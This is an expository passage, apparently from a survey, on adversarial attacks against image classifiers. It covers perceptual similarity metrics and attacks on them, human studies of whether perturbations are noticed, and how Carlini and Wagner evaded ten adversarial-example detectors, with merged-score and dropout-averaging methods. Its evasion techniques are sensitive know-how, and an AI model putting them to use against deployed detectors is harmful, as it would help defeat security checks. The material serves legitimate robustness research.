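In stAdv, each pixel of the new image takes its value from a slightly different position in the original. If a pixel of value 200 has a left neighbour of value 100 and the attack samples 0.3 of a pixel to the left, the new value is 0.7 × 200 + 0.3 × 100 = 170. This is a change of 30 brightness steps, far outside a budget of 8/255, although the edge has moved by less than a third of a pixel. In a flat area the same shift changes nothing. To keep the image from tearing or rippling, the attack adds a penalty whenever neighbouring pixels move by different amounts:

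Σ over neighbouring pixels p, q of √( (u_p − u_q)² + (v_p − v_q)² )

Here u and v are a pixel's horizontal and vertical displacements. The formula's value is zero when the entire image moves sideways, but the same shift can count as a major change under pixel norms and SSIM.

Attacks on speech recognition can use auditory masking in much the same way. A loud sound makes quieter sounds at nearby frequencies inaudible while it lasts and for a moment afterwards. MP3 compression relies on this effect to discard sounds that listeners would not hear. An attacker can divide a recording into short frames, estimate the threshold of hearing for each frequency in each frame, and penalise only the part of the perturbation above it. If speech raises the threshold at some frequency to 40 decibels, a perturbation of 35 decibels there incurs no penalty, while one of 45 is penalised for the 5 decibels above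 the threshold. Pauses mask very little, so a perturbation is easier to hear there, just as it is easier to see in a flat patch of an image. Schönherr and colleagues in 2018 and Qin and colleagues in 2019 built attacks on this principle.

### Attacking the metrics themselves

LPIPS and DISTS are built from neural networks, so small calculated changes should be able to mislead them too. Ghildyal and Liu (2023) tested this in *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, using human judgements that Zhang and colleagues had collected. In each case, people had compared two distorted versions of an image patch and chosen the one closer to the original. Ghildyal and Liu used only the 12,227 cases in which the choice was unanimous. They then perturbed the version that the metric rated closer until the metric rated the other one closer.

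The attack uses the metric to compare how far the target and the other version are from the original. If the target's distance is 0.1 and the other version's is 0.3, the other version accounts for 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.1) = 0.75 of the total. The attack follows the gradient that lowers this share, and the ranking flips when the share drops below 0.5.

PGD ran for 30 steps and could change each value by at most 0.03 on a scale from −1 to 1, or about 4 on a 0–255 scale. In a separate attack, Ghildyal and Liu used only the metric's scores and could change a single pixel by any amount. The flip rates below cover the cases where the metric agreed with people before the attack. The last column gives the share of all 12,227 cases that the metric still ranked correctly after PGD.

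| Metric | Correct before attack | Flipped by PGD | Flipped by one pixel | Correct after PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 80% | 24% | 43% | 61% |
| SSIM | 81% | 54% | 18% | 38% |
| LPIPS (AlexNet) | 92% | 78% | 82% | 20% |
| LPIPS (VGG) | 90% | 88% | 66% | 11% |
| DISTS | 91% | 21% | 67% | 72% |

LPIPS was among the most accurate metrics before the attack and the least accurate after it. DISTS was about as accurate on unaltered patches and resisted PGD best, so an accurate metric can also be robust. But DISTS was much weaker against the one-pixel attack.

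The one-pixel results are less surprising given that the patches were only 64 pixels a side. In a patch that small, turning one black pixel white adds about as much squared error as changing every pixel by 4 levels on the 0–255 scale. Larger images can also be harder to attack. On another set of pictures at 256 pixels a side, PGD flipped only 4% of DISTS's correct rankings and 6% of L2's, but 73% of those from the AlexNet version of LPIPS.

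Perturbations made for one metric also transferred to others, as they do between classifiers. Ghildyal and Liu attacked the AlexNet version of LPIPS with stAdv and kept 2,726 successful examples whose changes they could not see. These examples flipped 4% of correct rankings for L2, 6% for DISTS and about 31% for PIM, which was designed to tolerate small shifts. Adding ten steps of PGD raised the rates to 9%, 21% and about 34%.

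In these experiments, the metric exaggerated a change that the researchers could barely see, if at all. The opposite error, a low distance for a change that people do notice, matters more for judging whether an attack is hidden, since it is the one an attacker wants. Ghildyal and Liu tried a related attack, perturbing the less similar version to make it score as closer. An attack that uses LPIPS as its penalty also searches for low scores. It may succeed partly by finding changes that LPIPS underrates, so its final LPIPS score is poor evidence that people will miss them.

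### R-LPIPS

In *R-LPIPS*, Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues (2023) tried to make LPIPS more robust through adversarial training. They refitted the weights, but at each step they first perturbed one of the distorted patches to make the metric's prediction as wrong as possible. The table shows the metric's percentage agreement with human judgments before and after a PGD attack on one of the two patches, with a perturbation limit of 8/255. Guessing would score 50%.

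| Type of distortion | LPIPS | LPIPS, attacked | R-LPIPS | R-LPIPS, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur, noise and similar | 74.58 | 64.22 | 70.94 | 66.29 |
| Made by neural networks | 83.52 | 70.02 | 83.04 | 75.17 |
| Enlargement of small images | 71.36 | 58.92 | 71.77 | 63.28 |
| Automatic colouring | 65.53 | 58.72 | 65.55 | 57.98 |

R-LPIPS gains at most about 5 points under attack and loses slightly on automatic colouring. One likely reason is that it reweights the network's responses but keeps the same underlying features, which are easy to disturb.

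A second experiment looks much more favourable to R-LPIPS. Ghazanfari and colleagues altered ImageNet photographs by up to 0.05, or about 13 brightness steps, to change the network's responses as much as possible. Nearly all the altered photographs had an LPIPS distance above 0.5, the level at which Laidlaw and colleagues considered differences visible. Their R-LPIPS distances were far below 0.5, even when the attack targeted R-LPIPS directly. But the two metrics need not share a scale. Dividing every LPIPS score by ten would also bring the distances below 0.5, without making any ranking more reliable. The table avoids this problem because its results depend only on which patch scores closer.

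The same doubt affects Ghazanfari and colleagues' attacks on classifiers. They replaced LPIPS with R-LPIPS in the attacks from Laidlaw and colleagues and kept the limit at 0.5. This reduced one defended CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy under attack from 9.8% to 0.2%. If R-LPIPS gives lower scores in general, the same limit allows larger changes, so we would expect a stronger attack. Ghazanfari and colleagues describe the perturbations as invisible.

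### Why recent papers report several scores

Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization*, report nine scores. Six compare each altered image with its original, including PSNR, multi-scale SSIM, LPIPS and DISTS. Two rate the altered image alone, and one of these, NIQE, measures how far the image's statistics depart from those of natural photographs. The ninth, FID, compares the whole set of altered images with the set of originals. Dai and colleagues say they use so many because metrics can give conflicting results on adversarial images and an attacker can optimise against any one of them.

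Their results contain clear disagreements. The table shows attacks prepared on one ImageNet network at a budget of 16/255, with success rates averaged over that network and seven others. MI-FGSM is an iterated form of the fast gradient sign method that carries part of each step's direction over to the next. OPS samples gradients from around the current image. ST is an addition that Dai and colleagues propose. PSNR should be high and the other three scores low.

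| Attack | Success | PSNR | LPIPS | DISTS | NIQE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 32% | 28.6 | 0.155 | 0.172 | 8.3 |
| MI-FGSM | 43% | 26.9 | 0.289 | 0.215 | 13.1 |
| MI-FGSM with ST | 44% | 29.5 | 0.198 | 0.189 | 10.4 |
| OPS | 96% | 26.2 | 0.293 | 0.276 | 6.8 |

Of the four attacks, OPS has the worst PSNR, LPIPS and DISTS scores but the best NIQE score. A paper that reported only NIQE could present OPS as the least conspicuous.

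Attacks with the same budget can also differ in how much they change a typical pixel value. ST penalises the largest change to any pixel value during the search. The largest change usually still ends up at 16 steps, but probably fewer values reach it. With ST, the PSNR of MI-FGSM rises from 26.9 to 29.5, which means the typical change falls from about 11.5 steps to 8.6, and the attack succeeds slightly more often.

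Dai and colleagues also argue that comparing attacks at the same budget is misleading. Zhengyu Zhao and colleagues had tested 23 transfer attacks at 16/255 and found that many strong ones looked worse than plain PGD. But PGD succeeds only about a third of the time at that budget. Stronger attacks can match its success rate with much smaller changes, and at equal success rates they scored better on the metrics shown. Dai and colleagues therefore vary the budget from 2/255 to 32/255 and plot success against each score.

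Even when all nine scores agree, the evidence is weaker than it may seem because the scores are not independent. LPIPS and DISTS both use networks trained on ImageNet, and perturbations that Ghildyal and Liu designed against one metric often caused errors in others. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that none of their scores matches human perception exactly, and they did not test their images on people.

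## Asking people: experiments on whether the changes are seen

Most papers on adversarial attacks call their perturbations imperceptible without testing them on people. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (Sen, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 32 papers and found that 27, each with more than 100 citations, relied on pixel norms. A fifth of the 27 assumed without evidence that the norms match human perception. Half used them because earlier papers had, and the rest gave no reason.

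Sharif and colleagues had already argued in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* (2018) that a small Lp distance between two images is neither necessary nor sufficient for them to look alike. It is not necessary because a slight shift or rotation can produce a large distance while barely changing how the image looks. To show that it is not sufficient, they altered small pictures, such as MNIST digits, and asked people what they saw. People could give different answers for two versions at the same L0, L2 or L∞ distance from the original.

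Sen and colleagues objected that this is the wrong question for an attacker who wants to stay hidden, because people can notice that something is wrong with a photograph long before they change their minds about what it shows. So the researchers tested directly whether people noticed the changes.

### The smallest change people notice

In one experiment, 68 people recruited online viewed photographs of a panda, a macaw and a cat, each 299 by 299 pixels. They pressed the right arrow key to strengthen a perturbation by one step and the left arrow key to weaken it, then submitted the image when it first looked different from the original. The ten perturbations ranged from changing a single colour value to changing the whole image, and two of them came from the fast gradient sign method and PGD. In four extra trials, the picture suddenly became very noisy at step 20. People who did not respond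 within two steps of that point were excluded, which left 42.

If a norm matched human perception, all the just-noticeable versions of a photograph would lie at the same distance from it. Sen and colleagues changed 288 red values in a photograph of a cat, all by the same amount. The median participant noticed the change at 62 brightness steps when the values were scattered at random, but at 37 when they lay around the cat's eyes. This difference rules out every Lp norm, because Lp norms depend only on how many values change and by how much, not on where they are.

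Visibility also depends on which colours are changed. In the panda image, people noticed a change to 288 scattered red values at a median of 57.5 steps. When the 288 values were instead all three colours of 96 scattered pixels, they noticed at a median of 31. Changing more of the picture can make a perturbation harder to see. People noticed a change to a block of 101 by 101 pixels in the middle of the panda at 6 steps, but a change to the entire image only at 9.5. Sen and colleagues suspect that the black-and-white animal made the edge of the block stand out.

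The usual budget of 8/255 therefore allows some changes that people can see and excludes some that they can't. People noticed the fast gradient sign perturbation of the panda at 4 steps. (The well-known panda image that was misclassified as a gibbon changed by only about one step.) But they noticed a change to a block of 8 by 12 pixels on the cat only at 35 steps, and the Inception V3 classifier misclassified the cat as a lynx from 20 steps. A defender who considers only changes of up to 8 steps would miss this attack, which a person looking at the picture would not notice either.

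Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Popular Imperceptibility Measures in Visual Adversarial Attacks are Far from Human Perception*, used the same experiment to calculate how poorly each measure matches human perception. For each photograph, they took the median just-noticeable distance for every kind of perturbation and divided the largest by the smallest, which would give 1 for a perfect measure.

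| Measure | Panda | Macaw | Cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 142.6 | 95.7 | 89.7 |
| L3 | 17.8 | 11.9 | 11.2 |
| L∞ | 14 | 14.3 | 14 |
| 1 − SSIM | 27,913 | 56,933 | 11,786 |
| Inception V3's last hidden layer (L2) | 512 | 683 | 381 |

The rarely used L3 norm also came closest in their earlier analysis, which compared how much each measure varied across all the just-noticeable images. The figures probably exaggerate SSIM's faults, because two of the perturbations changed a single colour value. Such a change hardly affects the SSIM of a whole image, so the ratio divides by a number very close to zero. Participants gave up without noticing a difference in about half of the single-value trials, and the table omits those trials.

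The experiment used only three photographs and did not include LPIPS. Participants could also go back to the original whenever they liked, which someone checking images in practice may not be able to do.

### Two studies that seem to disagree

In two more recent studies, people judged images one at a time. The results were very different, although both studies used the same limit on the size of the changes. Redgrave and Czajka ran a survey alongside their work on adversarial training. Zhao and colleagues tested images that M-Attack-V2 had altered to mislead commercial models.

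| | Redgrave and Czajka | Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 330 | 10 groups of unstated size |
| Images per person | 50, all of birds | 50, of varied subjects |
| Share altered | 80% | 50% |
| Altered images flagged at 8/255 | over 80% | 27.4% |
| Altered images flagged at 16/255 | not tested | 42% |
| Clean images flagged | shown only in a graph | 6.9% (8/255), 2% (16/255) |

A high detection rate can simply mean that people readily answered "perturbed", since someone who always gives that answer catches every altered image. Redgrave and Czajka's participants had some reason to favor that answer, because four in five of the images they saw were altered.

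Signal detection theory can show how much this might explain. It assumes that the suspicion images arouse follows one bell curve for clean images and another for altered ones, and that people answer "perturbed" when their suspicion passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more altered images but also flags more clean ones. At 8/255, Zhao and colleagues' participants flagged 27.4% of altered images and 6.9% of clean ones, which puts the two bell curves about 0.9 standard deviations apart. If Redgrave and Czajka's participants differed only in having a lower threshold, they would have had to flag about 48% of clean images to flag 80% of altered ones.

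That is hard to reconcile with the participants' other answers. Redgrave and Czajka report that people almost always missed perturbations of 1/255. Participants who flagged half of the clean images would surely have flagged about half of these images too. The perturbed birds must really have been easier to spot.

False alarms also affect how to interpret Zhao and colleagues' own figures. Between 8/255 and 16/255, the detection rate rose only from 27.4% to 42%, but false alarms fell from 6.9% to 2%. By the same calculation, the curves moved from 0.9 to about 1.9 standard deviations apart, so the altered images became roughly twice as easy to distinguish, while people became more cautious about calling an image perturbed. Zhao and colleagues stress that 58% of the images at 16/255 went unnoticed, but when people did call an image perturbed, they were almost always right.

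Several differences between the studies probably made the birds easier:

- **Preparation.** Redgrave and Czajka first showed people a clean image next to one perturbed at 8/255, then another next to one perturbed at 1/255. Participants therefore knew what kind of noise to look for. Zhao and colleagues told people to look for perturbations but describe no such examples.
- **Repetition.** Each participant in the bird survey saw ten photographs in five versions each, one clean and four perturbed. Anyone who remembered an earlier version could compare.
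- **Image type.** Many photographs of birds have a smooth background of sky, water or blurred leaves, where grain stands out. Neither study tested this directly.
- **Attack type.** At a budget of 8/255, M-Attack-V2 changes a pixel value by about 6 steps on average. Standard white-box attacks on a classifier tend to push more of the values to the limit.

The last of these has some experimental support. In a separate test, Zhao and colleagues gave each of ten people 40 perturbed images, ten from each of four attacks, all with a budget of 16/255. But they told participants that exactly half of the images were perturbed, and asked them to pick the 20 that looked most perturbed.

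| Attack | Average change per value | Share picked as perturbed |
|---|---|---|
| AnyAttack | about 14 steps | 84% |
| SSA-CWA | about 15 steps | 54% |
| M-Attack-V2 | about 10 steps | 32% |
| M-Attack | about 8 steps | 30% |

Every attack had the same budget, but people picked AnyAttack's images more than twice as often as M-Attack's. The size of the average change explains only part of this, because SSA-CWA changed the images slightly more than AnyAttack and people picked its images much less often. The percentages rank the attacks but are not detection rates. Everyone had to pick 20 of 40 images, so the four percentages average 50% however visible the perturbations are, and adding a cruder attack would have made M-Attack's changes seem harder to see.

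The dispute over 8/255 hardly matters for an attacker with access to the model. Attacks at 1/255 left Redgrave and Czajka's ordinarily trained bird classifiers with almost no correct answers, and people almost always missed changes of that size in photographs from the same collection. Attackers without access need larger changes, which people may well notice. People in the bird survey spotted changes of 4/255 more often than not, yet M-Attack-V2 succeeded on the GPT-6 models at most a fifth of the time at that size.

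### Seeing the original alongside

How often people find an alteration when comparing two images side by side depends on the answers they may give, though the comparison itself should make the alteration easier to find. In *An h-Space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-Shot Personalization*, Xu, Kamath and colleagues (2025) tested noise that people can add to photographs of their faces to stop image generators from learning them. Each of 26 volunteers saw 30 pairs of images at each of three noise budgets (4/255, 8/255 and 16/255), giving 780 judgements per budget. For each pair, they could answer that the first image was perturbed, that the second was, or that the two were the same.

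One image in every pair was perturbed, so "the same" was always wrong. Volunteers who saw no difference would score 0% if they said so and about 50% if they guessed between left and right. A high error rate therefore shows that the noise is hard to see, but there is no single chance level to compare it with. When Xu and colleagues inspected the images themselves, they found it hard to see any change at 4/255, but the noise became more pronounced above 8/255, at least when they zoomed in.

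*IAP* (Dutta and Zhang, 2025) used a similar format with 28 people who had a background in machine learning, most of whom already knew about adversarial examples. Each saw 20 pairs of a clean image and an attacked one. Both attacks changed only a square patch covering 14% of the picture. PGD altered the patch in half of the pairs, changing each pixel by up to 16/255, and IAP, a method with no limit on how much a pixel may change, altered it in the other half.

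People identified 94.5% of the PGD patches and 4.2% of the IAP patches. IAP chooses a place that is important to the classifier but has enough texture to hide changes. It then penalises changes in smooth areas and adjusts red, green and blue together, because people are less likely to notice changes in brightness than in colour. The result supports Sen and colleagues' finding, from three photographs, that where and how an attacker changes an image can matter far more than the largest change to any pixel.

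The 4.2% may still be somewhat low. The PGD patches, mixed in with the others, gave participants an obvious example of an attack. With that example in mind, someone might dismiss a fainter oddity and choose the option that both images looked clean. A test with only IAP patches would show how much the PGD patches affected the result.

### SCOOTER: attacks without a pixel limit

Unrestricted attacks do not limit changes by a pixel norm. They alter an image's colours, textures or details in ways meant to look natural, so the claim that they are imperceptible depends entirely on how the images look to people. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) tested six of these attacks on 346 people, with a separate group of 50 to 74 for each attack.

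Each participant rated 50 clean ImageNet photographs and 50 images altered by one attack, on a scale from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). They saw one image at a time and usually had no original for comparison. They also saw six images that served as attention checks.

Fazlija and colleagues used a stricter statistical test than usual. They required positive evidence that the average ratings of altered and clean images were within 0.2 points of each other. They chose that margin based on how much the average rating of clean images had varied in their first three experiments. Most studies look for a difference between two groups, but failing to find a significant one doesn't prove the groups are alike, because a small or careless study can easily miss a real difference.

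All six attacks failed. In the table, the success rate is the share of images that fooled the classifier, and the gap is the difference between the two human ratings. The first three attacks change colours, and the other three use diffusion models, which generate images from noise.

| Attack | Success | People, altered images | People, clean images | Gap | GPT-4o, altered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
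| SemanticAdv | 14% | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 | −0.91 |
| cAdv | 31% | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 | −1.41 |
| Natural Color Fool | 92% | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 | −1.50 |
| DiffAttack | 45% | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 | −1.51 |
| AdvPP | 8% | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 | 0.50 |
| ACA | 43% | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 | −0.63 |

The smallest gap is more than five times the margin, so a somewhat looser margin would not have changed the result. AdvPP came closest to passing but fooled the classifier only 8% of the time. Natural Color Fool, which fooled it most often, was the easiest to spot. SemanticAdv, the simplest of the six attacks, only shifts an image's hue and saturation, yet people rated its images as more real than those of every other attack except AdvPP.

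People rated clean images lower when the altered ones were harder to spot. They gave clean photographs about 0.9 to 1.0 in four of the experiments, but 0.59 when shown alongside AdvPP images and 0.72 alongside ACA images. They also took about 23 minutes over those two tests, compared with 18 or 19 for the others. A subtle attack can make people distrust genuine images too, an effect that detection rates alone don't show.

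SCOOTER may overstate how visible these attacks are, for two reasons. Participants first had to pick out the altered image in at least five of six practice pairs, and between 14 and 28 people in each experiment failed. Those who remained were probably better than average at spotting alterations. The attacks also had to fool an adversarially trained classifier, which may have required larger changes. Fazlija and colleagues note that the images in the original papers look less heavily altered than theirs. They checked how well the altered images transferred to four ordinary networks and found almost no relation between transfer and visibility. This check is inconclusive because the images were still made to fool the robust classifier. A better check would repeat the attacks against an ordinary network and ask people to rate the results.

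Automatic quality scores were a poor substitute for the participants' ratings. A ranking that combined eight such scores put Natural Color Fool first, although people gave its images the lowest ratings. The best single score, TOPIQ, rarely correlated above 0.3 with human ratings of individual images.

Fazlija and colleagues also gave the images to GPT-4o, one at a time, to rate on the same scale. Rating a full set of 2,966 images would cost about $4.90, compared with about £215 for a study with people. GPT-4o gave positive ratings to 96% of clean photographs and negative ratings to between 89% and 95% of the images from four of the attacks. It gave negative ratings to only 61% of ACA's images and 29% of AdvPP's. On average, GPT-4o rated AdvPP's images as real, while people rated them as modified. A researcher can reasonably use such a model to reject an obviously visible attack before paying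 for a study, but a good rating from it is not evidence that people would be fooled. The model was least reliable on AdvPP, which was also the attack people found hardest to detect.

### Being influenced without noticing

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), Elsayed and colleagues tested whether perturbations affect what people see in a picture, rather than whether people notice them. They made perturbations that worked on a group of networks and allowed changes of up to 32 brightness steps, which people can see on a screen if they have time to look. Participants saw each image for less than a tenth of a second and then chose between two answers, such as cat and dog.

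People made more mistakes on the perturbed images than on clean ones. Noise makes any picture harder to recognise, which could explain this result, so Elsayed and colleagues also added the same perturbation upside down. The flipped noise was just as strong but caused fewer mistakes. In another test, neither of the two answers offered was correct, and people more often chose the one that the perturbation was designed to produce. The perturbations must therefore have pushed people towards a particular class, at least at a glance.

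Zhou and Firestone's *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2019) is sometimes cited for the same conclusion, but it tested whether people could guess which label a network had chosen for an image. The images were mostly ones that look strange to anyone, such as abstract patterns that a network confidently labels as everyday objects. People did better than chance, which shows that they can often work out why a network made a mistake, but not that they make the same mistake or would miss a faint perturbation. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers replied in 2020 that the agreement between people and networks is weak and varies greatly with the images and the alternative labels on offer.

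Veerabadran and colleagues removed the time limit in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023). They made two perturbed versions of the same photograph, for example of a vase, so that a network would classify one as a cat and the other as a truck. They showed people both versions together and asked which looked more like a cat. Neither looks like a cat, and people generally felt they were guessing. But people chose the version perturbed towards "cat" more often than chance, even when no pixel value had changed by more than 2 steps.

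Both versions were perturbed, so people could not have succeeded just by finding the noisier one. The effect was small and appeared only across many forced choices. Participants did not have to say what the picture showed, so the experiment gives no reason to think anyone would mistake the vase for a cat. It does suggest that perturbations can slightly sway people at a size that Redgrave and Czajka's participants did poorly at detecting, even though they were looking for them.

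## Ten detectors that failed, and a theorem about detection

An automatic detector may catch perturbations that people miss. Early defences tried to make networks classify adversarial examples correctly, with little success, so several groups tried what looked like an easier task, detecting altered images and refusing to classify them. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten detectors from seven papers and got past all of them.

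Carlini and Wagner considered attackers with three levels of knowledge. A zero-knowledge attacker is unaware of the detector and attacks only the classifier. A perfect-knowledge attacker has the parameters of both. A limited-knowledge attacker knows how the defender trained the detector but has neither its parameters nor its exact training data. This attacker trains a copy on similar data and attacks the copy, relying on the same adversarial inputs to fool the original. An attack designed with knowledge of the detector is called an adaptive attack.

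### What the detectors looked for

Carlini and Wagner used their own L2 attack throughout, always targeting a chosen wrong label. The middle column of the table shows how each detector performed against an attacker unaware of it. The last column shows the average L2 distance an adaptive attack needed without and with the detector.

| Detector | Attacker unaware | Adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|
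| Extra "adversarial" class | MNIST: caught 98.5% | MNIST: 2.05 → 2.26 |
| Separate yes-or-no network | MNIST: caught 98% | MNIST: 2.05 → 2.31 |
| Network reading inner layers | CIFAR-10: caught 81%, 28% false alarms | CIFAR-10: 0.169 → 0.227 |
| Principal components of the image | Worked on MNIST, not CIFAR-10 | Avoided the suspicious components |
| Classifier limited to the main components | – | Easier than attacking an ordinary convolutional network |
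| Principal components of inner layers | MNIST: caught 62%, 37% false alarms | Not needed |
| Statistical test on a set of images | Failed on both | Not needed |
| Density of similar training images | Worked on MNIST, not CIFAR-10 | MNIST: 2.05 → 3.81 |
| Blurring | MNIST: undid 80% of attacks | No increase |
| Random dropout | Caught 75% on MNIST, 95% on CIFAR-10 | MNIST: 2.05 → 3.68; CIFAR-10: about fivefold, to 1.1 |

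The first three detectors are networks trained to recognise adversarial examples. To build the extra-class detector, the designers attack every training image, label the results "adversarial" and retrain the classifier with that additional class. On MNIST, it caught 98.5% of attacks and classified half of the rest correctly, so fewer than one attack in a hundred worked. On CIFAR-10, it did badly even against an attacker who didn't know about the detector, and had to flag 40% of clean images to catch 70% of attacks.

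Principal component analysis describes each image as a weighted sum of fixed patterns, ordered by how much the training images vary along them. One group had noticed that the last patterns have unusually large weights in adversarial digits. Carlini and Wagner traced this to the border around MNIST digits, where the pixels are almost always exactly 0. The last 74 of the 784 patterns lie mostly in that border, so their weights are close to zero in real digits and grow when an attack slightly changes the border pixels. The detector relied on this quirk of MNIST, and the difference disappeared on CIFAR-10. Even on MNIST, an attacker can evade the detector by leaving those weights unchanged.

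Two detectors used statistics. One used maximum mean discrepancy, a test that compares a set of images with a set of clean ones and estimates whether both could come from the same source. It did not detect the attack in a set of 100 digits or in a set of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. The other, a density detector, checks whether an image's representation in the last hidden layer lies close to those of training images with the same label. On CIFAR-10, 80% of adversarial examples scored as more typical of their new class than the original photographs had scored for their original class.

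The first of the last two detectors blurs the image by replacing each pixel with the average of the 3-by-3 block around it. The second uses dropout, which switches off a random selection of the network's units. It classifies the image 30 times with different selections and flags the image if the answers vary too much.

Some of the original results looked better because the designers had tested their detectors against weaker attacks. The inner-layer detector caught 99% of examples made with the fast gradient sign method or JSMA, but only 81% of those made with Carlini and Wagner's attack, with many false alarms.

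### One more condition for the attacker

To an attacker, a detector adds one condition to the search:

minimise ‖δ‖, provided that the classifier gives x + δ the label t **and** the detector accepts x + δ

An attacker needs no new method to beat the extra-class detector, because the retrained network is just a classifier with eleven classes. If it labels an image "3", it has not labelled it "adversarial". The attack on this network succeeded every time, and the average distance rose only from 2.05 to 2.26. If the change were spread evenly over the 784 pixels, each pixel would change by about 21 brightness steps instead of 19.

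Geometry suggests why evading the detector as well can add so little distance. Suppose the attacker has to move an image 2.05 in one direction to change its label, and 0.95 at right angles to that to satisfy the detector. The total distance is √(2.05² + 0.95²) = 2.26, only 0.21 more than changing the label alone. Real boundaries are curved, and the two aims can conflict, but an image with hundreds or thousands of pixel values offers many directions that help with one aim without harming the other. To stop the attack, a detector must reject every mislabeled image within the attacker's reach, which is much harder than rejecting only those produced by an attacker unaware of the detector.

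When the detector is a separate network, the attacker can merge it with the classifier by inventing an eleventh score:

score for "adversarial" = (1 + D) × highest class score

Here D is the detector's raw output, which is positive when it flags the image. If the highest class score is 5.1 and D is 0.4, the eleventh score is 7.1, so the image is labeled "adversarial". If D is −0.3, the eleventh score is 3.6, so the image keeps its class label. The attacker then runs the usual attack on the merged scores. Multiplying by the highest class score keeps all eleven on a similar scale, so one value of the constant c can work throughout the search.

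To attack the density detector, Carlini and Wagner added a penalty to the loss that disappears once the image looks more typical than half of the training images. The attack worked, but people could begin to notice the changes at its distance of 3.81.

Dropout was the hardest detector to beat. Carlini and Wagner first merged the scores as above, and the detector still caught 60% of the adversarial examples. If they had stopped there, the defence would have seemed fairly successful. But the detector computes its measure of uncertainty from softmax probabilities, which gave the attack poorly scaled slopes. They then attacked many randomly thinned versions of the network at once, so that nearly any selection of units would give the same wrong answer, and succeeded 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10 the distance rose to 1.1, or about 5 brightness steps per value. Judging by eye, they describe these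 changes as imperceptible, but dropout is the only one of the ten detectors that they did not consider completely broken.

Keeping the detector's parameters secret did not help much. Carlini and Wagner trained two extra-class networks on separate halves of the data, attacked one and tested the resulting adversarial examples on the other. The attack succeeded 98% of the time both with and without the detector, at an average distance of 5.3 with it and 5.1 without it.

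### From detecting at ε to classifying at ε/2

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2022) proves that a good detector can be turned into a good classifier. This is a more general reason to doubt new detectors than the ten failures, which do not show that the next detector will fail too.

Let f be a classifier that may also reject an input. It is robust at distance ε on an image x with true label y if it labels x correctly and, for every image within ε of x, either answers y or rejects. The theorem states that if f is robust at distance ε on a share p of all images, then there is a classifier g that never rejects and is robust at distance ε/2 on at least the same share.

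Given an input z, g works as follows:

1. Run f on z. If f gives a label, return that label.
2. If f rejects z, search all the images within ε/2 of z for one that f accepts, and return its label. If there is none, guess.

To prove the theorem, take an image x on which f is robust at distance ε, and let an attacker change it to some z within ε/2. If f accepts z, its answer must be y, because z is well within ε of x. If f rejects z, the search is certain to find something, because x itself lies within ε/2 of z and f accepts x. The search may find a different image, z′, but that image cannot be far from x:

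d(x, z′) ≤ d(x, z) + d(z, z′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

By the triangle inequality, which holds for every metric, the distance from x to z′ is at most the distance from x to z plus the distance from z to z′. So z′ lies within ε of x. Since f accepts z′, and y is the only label f can give an accepted image within ε of x, g returns y. This holds for every x on which f is robust, which proves the theorem.

Suppose f is robust to changes of up to 8 brightness steps, and a pixel in x has the value 100. The attacker can raise it to at most 104. The search can then raise it to at most 108, which is still within f's limit.

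Tramèr compares this to error-correcting codes. Suppose a sender transmits each bit three times, so that the only valid messages are 000 and 111. The receiver can detect one or two errors, because they always produce an invalid message such as 011. To correct the message, the receiver picks the nearest valid one. This works for only one error, as when 000 becomes 010. If two bits of 000 flip to give 011, the receiver wrongly picks 111. In the theorem, clean images correspond to valid messages, and the perturbation corresponds to the errors.

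Tramèr also proves a converse. Given a classifier that is robust at ε/2, a detector can reject any input within ε/2 of an image that the classifier labels differently. Suppose the classifier is robust on x, an attacker moves x by up to ε, and the detector accepts the result. The point halfway between the two images is within ε/2 of each, so it must have the same label as both, and the label is still correct. This argument needs a halfway point, which always exists under the L2 and L∞ norms. The detector also rejects the clean images on which the classifier was not robust.

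### Twelve implausible claims

The classifier g is far too slow to use, because nobody knows an efficient way to search every image within a given distance for one that a deep network accepts. Tramèr wanted to check published claims. A detector's claimed result at ε implies a classifier with the same robust accuracy at ε/2, and researchers have much better evidence about what classifiers can do.

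He applied this to 14 published detectors. Where a paper gave only error rates, he subtracted all of them from 100%. For instance, one CIFAR-10 detector had a 5% classification error rate, a 20% false alarm rate and a 19% missed attack rate, which leaves a robust accuracy of at least 56%. The table shows this detector and several others.

| Data and year of the detector | Claimed at ε | Robust accuracy with detection | Best classifier at ε/2 |
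|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2018 | L∞, 20/255 | at least 81% | 59% |
| CIFAR-10, 2019 | L∞, 26/255 | at least 80% | 44% |
| CIFAR-10, 2019 | L2, 2.9 | at least 75% | 30% |
| CIFAR-10, 2021 | L2, 4.0 | at least 56% | 10% |
| ImageNet, 2017 | L∞, 10/255 | at least 76% | 30% |
| CIFAR-10, 2019 | L∞, 8/255 | at least 66% | 79% |
| ImageNet, 2019 | L∞, 2/255 | at least 30% | 55% |

For 12 of the 14 detectors, the claimed results implied a classifier more robust than any that existed at the time, though none of the papers mentioned such a breakthrough. Only the claims in the last two rows implied less robustness than the best classifiers had. Classifiers have improved since, but the claim in the first row still looks implausible. It implies 81% robust accuracy at a perturbation budget of 10/255, while the CIFAR-10 record at the smaller budget of 8/255 is 73.71%.

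The 2021 detector's designers also reported robustness on MNIST to changes of 8.9 in L2 distance. This is impossible as stated, because 8.9 is more than the average distance between a digit and the nearest digit of another class. An attacker allowed changes that large could often replace an image of a 3 with a real image of an 8.

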